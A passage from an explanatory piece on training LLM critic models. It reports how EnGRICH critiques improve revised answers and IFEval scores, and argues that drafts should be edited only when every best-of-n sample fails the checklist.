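When the researchers removed this bonus, the share of correct choices with unreliable reasons rose from 17% to 26%. They also had two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-14B, use the critiques to revise answers to mathematics problems, programming problems and general requests. Critiques from the EnGRICH model improved the answers more than those from models trained in other ways. In a separate test, the researchers used the critic's judgements as rewards to train a small Qwen model. Its IFEval score rose from 84.8% to 87.1%, whereas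 rewards from a critic trained only to choose correctly lowered it to 83.7%.

However, editing the winner can reduce compliance. In the earlier example, revision helped only when fewer than 75% of drafts complied, and best-of-4 with the example grader already reaches 81%. Editing every winner at the same rates of repair and damage would lower that by 2.4 percentage points.

A safer rule is to edit only when every draft fails the checklist. On average prompts, the example grader rejects all four drafts 1.3% of the time, so edits would be rare. On a hard prompt where only a quarter of drafts comply, it rejects all four about 9% of the time. Hard prompts are also where another sample is least likely to succeed and where a critique that identifies the broken constraint can help most.
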